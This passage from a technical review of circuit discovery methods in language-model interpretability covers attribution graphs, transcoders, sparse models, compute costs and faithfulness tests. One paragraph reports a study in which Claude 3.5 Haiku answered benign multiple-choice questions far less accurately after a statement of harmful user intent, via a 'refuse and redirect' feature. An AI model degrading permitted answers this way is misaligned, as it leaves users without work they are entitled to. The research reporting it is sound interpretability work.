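where *aₛ* is the source's activation and *w* adds up every path from *s* to *t* through residual connections and frozen attention heads. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. With invented numbers, suppose that a "Texas" feature with activation 5 reaches a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.4, contributing 2.0. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and an error node contributes −0.5. The input to "say Austin" is 3.0, and if its threshold is lower than that, its activation is 3.0 too.

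Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total entering the same node. In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 of 4.0, or 0.5. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If *A* now stands for the table of all these shares, the combined strength of paths of every length is

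*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The cost depends on the threshold, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Their completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, so it differs from the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used:

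| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make them readable, researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts may matter to an acronym only because the word starts with D, so they can be grouped together. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a later attempt to automate the work by grouping features that respond similarly to a set of test prompts, but reports tests only on short factual prompts in a small model.

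The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. In the last step, researchers test it by suppressing or boosting a supernode in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the attribution graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features. A more direct path runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

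When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The team then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the two-step account than suppression alone, because suppressing features can change a model's answer in many ways, and the account predicted this specific answer.

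The interventions are less precise than the graph. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the team usually pushed them to negative multiples of their original values, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. The team also had to choose which range of layers to intervene in, and in the case studies in *Circuit Tracing* they typically chose the range with the largest effect. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because with attention frozen, changing one feature is almost bound to change the features directly connected to it. The informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the output.

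Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, removing every feature in turn. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In separate tests, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

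### Where the graphs mislead or go blank

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One cause of failure is reconstruction error, which the graphs represent as error nodes. These nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the team couldn't tell what triggered the model's refusal.

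The graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin".

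Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the number of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the correct outputs. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. There is preliminary evidence that, in real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. For the Dallas prompt, the bias toward fewer steps makes the two-step path more credible, because the transcoder tends to omit steps rather than add them, but it makes the direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" more doubtful, since that path could be an artefact of the bias.

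The largest gap comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step, where a head finds that word because "Aunt" came before it. A graph for IOI would have the same gap. It could connect "John" in the prompt to "John" in the output, but it would leave out the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on attention, which is how the model avoids "Mary".

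### Explaining where heads attend

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. Before normalisation across positions, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the querying position and the residual stream at the position it might attend to. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

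score = Σ *aᵢ bⱼ* (*uᵢ*ᵀ *W vⱼ*) + terms with biases and errors

Here *aᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, *bⱼ* and *vⱼ* are those of a feature on the key side, and *W* combines the head's query and key weights. Listing the largest terms shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. This is impractical with transcoders because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, they lost the linear treatment of MLP layers, so their explanation of those layers is more specific to the prompt.

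In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads search both for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" in the key side of these heads, the model switched to generic aunt names. In multiple-choice questions, heads attend to the right option partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. The team could not fully trace how the model computes that feature, because error nodes hid some of its inputs. Another limitation is that the method explains the score at a single position, whereas attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare.

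Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which attention accounts for most of the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1% after the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in most cases, but a "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with features for harmful content and reduced how much the attention heads attended to that option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option instead did not consistently restore the answer. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

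Other researchers have also broken attention into features. The research group OpenMOSS combined transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention layers. The interpretability website Neuronpedia offers the resulting graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas example. Each attention node lists the pairs of features that explain where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts.

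Another option is to retrain the model to use fewer attention links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every possible link between two tokens and train the model to close as many gates as it can without exceeding a set prediction error. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. Their prediction error was only slightly higher, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. These circuits describe only the retrained models, and the originals may do the same tasks differently.

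### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Training a second network takes a lot of compute and introduces errors, so it matters how much it improves on the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found in their comparisons that transcoders did much better than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that such comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Anthropic's baseline, for example, selected neurons by how active they were instead of estimating their effects with gradients.

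Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, made two changes to the usual set-up. An MLP layer computes each neuron's activation, then mixes the activations into an output vector. Earlier circuit studies treated the entries of that vector as neurons, although each entry is a mixture of the whole layer. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored neurons with RelP, which needs one backward pass, instead of integrated gradients, which needed ten.

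They tested the approach on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts per template for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their averages, the model still preferred the right verb form almost as strongly, and when they fixed only those 200, almost none of the preference remained. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

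The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated the Dallas example on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, and the search then returned 257. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and weakening "Texas" led it to name other states' capitals.

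The team already knew the six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the match with Claude less striking. The test of a single neuron is more convincing. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions of the same kind.

Building circuits from single neurons introduces no reconstruction error, and researchers can apply the method to any training checkpoint without training a new dictionary of features. But Arora and colleagues' main experiments compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders, so they don't show that neurons give attribution graphs as clear as those from cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *Comparing Sparsified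 MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so the two approaches may differ less than they appear to.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models whose circuits are small from the start. The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

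The circuits are much more detailed than those in earlier sections. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a part of the model reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight. The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the error below a target. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with a similar overall prediction error.

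One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first value as its key, which leads it to the opening mark. It copies the second value to the end of the string, where the sign determines which mark the model outputs.

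This account gives every weight in the circuit a role. It also explains how the head finds the right position, which attribution graphs with frozen attention can't do.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it fail by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use a similar mechanism.

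More complex behaviour was harder to isolate. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The team describes the circuit for a task that involves tracking a variable's type as only partly interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained one by one, which was not true of dense models.

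The method's main limit is scale. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models, so its value depends partly on what researchers can learn about dense models from sparse ones.

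Researchers trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. They changed the value in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a dense model with four layers, and the researchers chose by hand which values to change.

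## What the methods cost and how the cost grows with the model

When researchers train a sparse model, as Gao and colleagues did, most of the computation goes into training. With an ordinary model, most of it usually goes into searching for the circuit. On the same hardware, one method searches GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit in 21 seconds, while another takes more than five hours. The gap widens in larger models because some methods test edges one at a time and others score them all at once.

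### Counting passes through the model

Running times depend on the hardware and the code, so it helps to count forward passes instead. One forward pass runs the model once on a batch of prompts. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so it counts as two forward passes.

Count a forward pass as one unit of compute and a backward pass as two. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or four units, however many edges the graph has. EAP-IG with five steps needs two forward passes to save the nodes' outputs, then a forward and a backward pass for each step, or 17 units. Edge Pruning trains its mask on GPT-2 small for 3,000 steps. Each step takes at least one forward and one backward pass, or at least 9,000 units in total, though each pass covers only 32 prompts. ACDC runs one forward pass for each edge it tests, which can mean up to 32,491 passes in GPT-2 small.

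ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its cost is linear in the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out. Almost every node connects to every node in later layers, so the cost is roughly quadratic in the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues mistakenly state that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The number of possible circuits does grow exponentially, but ACDC doesn't try them all.

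In practice, ACDC often needs far fewer passes than there are edges, probably because it can skip the inputs of any node that has already lost all its outputs. Khadka counted 11,918 passes for IOI in GPT-2 small. Across ten behaviours, the count ranged from 3,401 to 19,940, or 10% to 61% of the edges. But an analyst who doesn't know the right threshold has to repeat the search with several, and Khadka tried three. EAP avoids these repeated searches because a single ranking gives a circuit of every size.

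### From 12 layers to 80

Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Lieberum and colleagues studied by hand, has 5,120 attention heads. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has the same number. If each head has its own query, key and value inputs, the method used earlier for GPT-2 small gives this edge count, with layers numbered *b* = 0 to 79:

1. Before layer *b* there are 1 + 65*b* sources, and the layer's heads read them through 64 × 3 = 192 inputs. Over all layers, this makes 39,452,160 edges.
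2. Each MLP layer reads the same sources and the 64 heads of its own layer, which adds 210,600 edges.
3. The output reads all 5,201 sources.

This model has 39,667,961 edges, 1,221 times as many as GPT-2 small, but only 33 times as many nodes. The number of edges is roughly 1.5 times the square of the total number of heads, so doubling either the layers or the heads per layer roughly quadruples it. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, the full formula gives 3.88 million edges, in line with the count that Bhaskar and colleagues report. Many recent models share keys and values between heads, which lowers the total.

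| Method | GPT-2 small, in forward passes | 80 layers of 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 17 | 17 |
| Edge Pruning | At least 9,000 | At least 18,000, with the 6,000 steps used on CodeLlama-13B |
| ACDC | Up to 32,491 | Up to 39.7 million |

Each pass also takes more compute in the larger model. Even at one second per pass, testing every edge with ACDC would take 459 days. If ACDC skipped the same share of edges as in Khadka's tests, it would still take 48 to 282 days.

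The gradient methods still need more arithmetic as the number of edges grows. After the passes, EAP multiplies two vectors for every edge at every token. In GPT-2 small, this adds about a fifth of the arithmetic of one forward pass. In the 80-layer model, with vectors of 8,192 numbers, it adds as much arithmetic as about 4.6 forward passes, which is more than the passes themselves take. Saving every node's output in that model as 16-bit numbers would take 85 megabytes per token, or 5.5 gigabytes for a 64-token prompt. The arithmetic and the memory are both manageable if the analyst processes a few prompts at a time.

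Memory is a more serious obstacle for methods that learn a mask. Edge Pruning gives each node its own mixture of clean and corrupted values, so during training the software has to store each earlier node's output separately instead of keeping a single running sum.

### Reported times, hardware and memory

Two later papers add timings for ACDC and other methods. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes ACDC faster by using less precise numbers for most of the calculation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) times six algorithms in its software library, CircuitKIT.

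| Method | Model and task | Hardware or memory | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | GPT-2 small, IOI, 200 prompts | One H100 GPU | 5 h 13 min | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
| EAP | Same | One H100 | 21 s | Same |
| Edge Pruning | Same | One H100 | 46 min | Same |
| Edge Pruning | CodeLlama-13B, logical expressions | 32 H100s, 600 GB of CPU memory | About 35 h | Same |
| ACDC | GPT-2 small, IOI | 6.23 GB | 99 min | Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025 |
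| ACDC with PAHQ | Same | 4.24 GB | 21 min | Same |
| ACDC | GPT-2 small, IOI, 256 prompts | – | 55 min | Seth and colleagues, 2026 |
| EAP-IG | Same | – | 87 s | Same |
| CD-T | Same | – | 25 s | Same |
| EAP-IG | Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters), IOI, 256 prompts | – | 6 min | Same |

It is safest to compare times from the same source. The three times for ACDC on IOI range from 55 minutes to over five hours because the studies used different code, thresholds and numbers of prompts. The CircuitKIT times on GPT-2 small also include two tests of the finished circuit. Still, the methods rank in the same order of speed across sources, and the CD-T time supports the claim by Hsu and colleagues that their method cuts the search from hours to seconds.

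Which method is fastest depends on the number of prompts. With 400 prompts instead of 200, ACDC took more than 11 hours and EAP took 43 seconds. With 100,000, EAP took 3 hours and 24 minutes, while Edge Pruning took 51 minutes because its number of training steps is fixed. The extra prompts also improved Edge Pruning's circuit slightly, reducing its KL divergence from 0.25 to 0.20. EAP's circuit got slightly worse, so there is little reason to run EAP on so many prompts.

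Each CodeLlama-13B run used about 1,120 GPU-hours, roughly 1,500 times as much as a run on GPT-2 small, with twice as many training steps. The model's weights take up only about 26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and 32 H100s have about 2,560 gigabytes of memory, so most of the hardware was needed for the search rather than to hold the weights. If the GPU time grows in proportion to the data the edges carry, a similar run on the 80-layer model would take around 18,000 GPU-hours.

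Gradient methods have scaled much better. Phi-2 has about 23 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but EAP-IG took only about four times as long on it. Scoring smaller units also added little time. In Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG took 140 seconds to score 528 heads and MLP layers, and 147 seconds to score almost 1.2 million neurons and channels of attention heads. A method that tests units one by one would need about 2,200 times as many tests for the smaller units.

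### Making each pass cheaper

PAHQ speeds up each pass of ACDC without changing its search. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the usual way to speed up a pass, storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, ruined ACDC's results. On IOI, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.98 to 0.53, about the same as guessing.

Rounding hides the small differences that ACDC measures. Between 8 and 16, the 8-bit format they used can represent only whole numbers. If the residual stream holds an 8 and a patch adds 0.3, the result rounds back to 8 and the patch appears to have no effect. ACDC then removes the edge, even if it matters.

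ACDC tests one edge at a time, so high precision matters most for the attention head that sends a value along that edge. PAHQ runs this head in 32 bits, the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in 16 bits. It stores the precise weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU while the low-precision calculation runs. The search took 20 minutes with this overlap and 94 minutes without it. PAHQ's area under the curve was 0.96, close to the original's.

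PAHQ cuts the time by about 80% and the memory by about a third, but it needs the same number of passes. In the 80-layer example, the same saving would reduce the running time from 459 days to 92. Wang, Yang and colleagues accept that they have not solved the problem for the largest models. PAHQ is also of little use for methods like EAP, because they score many edges at once and would need high precision for all of them.

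### Cheaper searches can return larger circuits

A fast search can leave more to interpret. Khadka compared ACDC with EAP-IG by finding the smallest circuit from each that reached a faithfulness of 0.9. The EAP-IG circuits used the logit difference or the task's own metric:

| Behaviour | Edges, ACDC | Edges, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 |
| Comparison of years | 84 | 100 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 |
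| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 |

On the first two behaviours, EAP-IG produced circuits of about the same size with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the others, its circuits were four to nine times larger. Syed and colleagues recommend running a gradient method first and then ACDC, which limits the computation needed. If the gradient method leaves 3,000 edges, ACDC needs at most 3,000 passes per threshold, whatever the size of the original model.

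### Costs paid once

Some methods require a lot of computation once, and later analyses reuse the result. Khadka's pruning policy took about 600,000 forward passes to train and about 2,500 to apply to each behaviour. ACDC averaged about 8,300 per behaviour, so the policy saves about 5,800 each time and makes up for its training after about 100 behaviours. The short extra training that improved its circuits adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour, which is more than the policy saves. Khadka does not claim that the method reduces total computation.

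Transcoders have a much larger initial cost. Anthropic hasn't published the dimensions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the 80-layer example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that a cross-layer transcoder for the 80-layer model has 30 million features, as many as the largest one for Haiku, spread evenly over the layers:

- Each feature reads one direction of 8,192 numbers. It writes a separate direction to its own layer and every later one, or 40.5 directions on average.
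- That makes about 340,000 numbers per feature and 10.2 trillion in all. In 16-bit numbers, they take up 20 terabytes, compared with 0.14 terabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model.
- If each feature wrote only to its own layer, the total would be about 1 terabyte.

Training also takes a lot of computation. The original model has to run on every token of training text to produce the values that the transcoder imitates. Just calculating which features are active then takes about 3.5 times as much arithmetic as the model's forward pass. Saving the inputs and outputs of all 80 MLP layers would avoid rerunning the model, but for a billion tokens they would fill 2.6 petabytes.

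Once trained, the same transcoder can be reused for every new prompt. Because the local replacement model is linear, one backward pass gives all the edges into one feature. With 235 active features per token, a 12-token prompt has about 2,800 active features, so its full graph takes about 2,800 backward passes, which software can run in batches. Starting from the output and tracing only the most influential features reduces the number of passes.

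Whether training a transcoder is worthwhile depends on how many prompts people study with it. If training took 5,000 GPU-hours (an invented figure), that would be 50 GPU-hours per prompt for 100 prompts and three GPU-minutes per prompt for 100,000. Releasing the transcoder publicly spreads the training over more prompts, and a description of a feature can be reused in every graph where the feature appears. But a transcoder fits one set of weights, so a new version of the model may need a new transcoder, whereas neuron circuits don't need one at all.

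### Which circuit questions are hard in principle

Faster hardware helps only if the number of steps stays manageable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how that number grows for many questions about circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, which contain only the kind of layer that transformers alternate with attention layers.

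Many circuit discovery problems are intractable in the worst case, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve such a problem for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Many of these problems remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough, or when some features of the network or circuit are small.

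These results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. When ACDC returns 211 edges for IOI, the search does not show whether 150 would have been enough. ACDC and EAP could still succeed on trained language models, because a worst-case proof needs only some networks to be hard, and trained models may be easier. Checking a proposed circuit on a given set of prompts takes only a few passes through the model.

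More modest guarantees are possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal". The weakest requires only that the circuit have at least one part whose removal breaks it. A stronger version, local minimality, requires that removing any single part break it. A locally minimal circuit still may not be the smallest, as an example based on one in the paper shows. Suppose a network should output *x*, and a circuit has three parts that output *x*, *y* and *y*. The circuit combines these outputs so that two equal values cancel. Removing either *y* alone gives a wrong answer, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one part.

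A stronger guarantee of minimality takes many more faithfulness checks. For a graph with *n* parts, a binary search reaches the weakest kind of minimality in about log₂ *n* checks, or 15 for the edges of GPT-2 small. Testing each part once, as ACDC does, takes *n* checks. Repeating that pass until no single part can be removed takes up to about *n*² checks, or roughly a billion for GPT-2 small.

Hadad and colleagues also replace the usual check on sample prompts with a proof. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous range. A similar proof covers a range of replacement values for the removed parts. In their experiments, tiny input changes broke circuits that had passed the usual sample checks, while the proofs ruled this out within the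 chosen range. However, each check requires a proof instead of a forward pass, and the experiments used standard vision networks rather than language models.

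## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues cover every input in a range, but analysts of language models still test circuits on samples of prompts. They check whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether that result holds when the test changes, whether any parts are missing or unnecessary, and whether a random subgraph would do as well. Testing the search method requires a network whose circuit is already known, or one that has no circuit to find. All of these tests apply to the subgraph, and a written explanation of what its parts do needs separate tests.

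### Faithfulness

Let *m* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ the model with every edge ablated. Normalised faithfulness is

*f* = (*m(C)* − *m*(∅)) / (*m(M)* − *m*(∅))

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses this form because 0 then means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the full model.

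Suppose the logit difference on IOI is 3.5 for the full model and −0.5 with every edge ablated. A circuit that reaches 2.7 has a faithfulness of (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, or 80%. Another circuit reaches 4.3, which gives 4.8 / 4.0 = 1.2, or 120%. The second circuit's logit difference in favour of "John" is larger than the full model's, probably because the circuit lacks parts that reduce the difference, such as the Negative Name Movers. Both circuits are 20 percentage points away from the full model, so the second is not a better explanation than the first.

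The full model always scores 100%, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size.

### How the details of the test change the score

Miller and colleagues kept the human-made IOI circuit fixed and varied only how they tested it. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by ablating whole heads at particular token positions, replacing the heads' outputs with averages.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
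|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from corrupted prompts instead of averages | Lower (statistically significant only for whole heads) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

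The last change affects only how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

Ablating edges at specific token positions is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, and it gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang's team much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

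Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

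They also recommend testing a circuit in the form the analyst states it. If the claim is about edges, the test should ablate edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, which can inflate the score because the components may use connections the search never identified. But on the IOI circuit, ablating edges gave the higher score, so an assessor can't assume that keeping every connection always raises it.

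Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run is a stricter test than restoring clean values inside the circuit during a corrupted run. Restoring clean values lets information from the clean prompt leave the circuit through edges that don't belong to it.

### Completeness and minimality

To test for completeness, the assessor removes the same set of parts *K* from the circuit and from the model. With *F* as the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

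|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

and it should be small for every *K*. Take an IOI circuit that has the three Name Movers but none of the Backup Name Movers, and suppose that it scores 3.4 against the model's 3.5. Removing the Name Movers lowers the model only to 3.3, because the backups take over, but lowers the circuit to 0.4. The incompleteness score rises from 0.1 to 2.9.

The minimality score of a part *v* measures what it contributes once the parts in *K* are gone:

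|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

A part belongs in the circuit if some choice of *K* makes this score large. Suppose the analyst adds the backup heads to the circuit. Removing one backup head from the intact circuit changes nothing, so its score is 0. With the Name Movers and the other backups already removed, removing that head lowers the logit difference from 0.9 to 0.5. Its score is then 0.4, or 11% of the model's logit difference, so the head has a role.

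The 26 heads of the IOI circuit allow about 67 million choices of *K*, too many to test them all. Assessors have to sample them, so how convincing a good completeness result is depends on how thoroughly they searched for choices that would give a bad one. Wang and colleagues found large gaps in their circuit only when they deliberately searched for them.

### Comparing the circuit with chance

None of these scores has an obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the scores with statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

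- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance that the team chose, the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of them.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** The assessor adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records how much the output changes. After thousands of repetitions, each of the circuit's own edges should matter more than 90% of these presumably useless ones.

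| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparison of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The year-comparison and IOI circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year-comparison circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

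The IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test because they could remove other heads before testing each one. Shi and colleagues removed one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so an edge that matters only as a backup looks unnecessary. Their equivalence test fails a circuit that scores very slightly worse than the model on every prompt, but passes one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data show no significant difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

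They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year-comparison circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the two circuits are not arbitrary selections, although a random circuit of that size probably still lacks some of the edges the task needs.

Removing the circuit from the model gave less useful results. When the team used values from corrupted prompts as replacements, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on IOI and the comparison of years. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

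### Searching a network with nothing to find

A search method may also build a circuit for a behaviour that the network doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset" networks, in which they shuffled the query, key and value weights in each layer and the MLP layers' biases. This destroys what the network has learned but preserves properties such as the average size of the values in each layer. They then had each method search the reset network for a circuit that reproduced the original network's output on the induction task.

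All the methods came much closer to the original output on the trained network than on the reset one, so their results do depend on what the network has learned. However, head importance scoring and subnetwork probing also got closer to that output on the reset network when the replacement values were zeros, and subnetwork probing still did so to some extent with corrupted values. Any improvement on a reset network comes from the search, so it gives a rough idea of how much of a circuit's apparent success on the trained network could be spurious.

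This control needs no answer key, so an analyst can run it on a new behaviour.

### Agreement with human-made circuits

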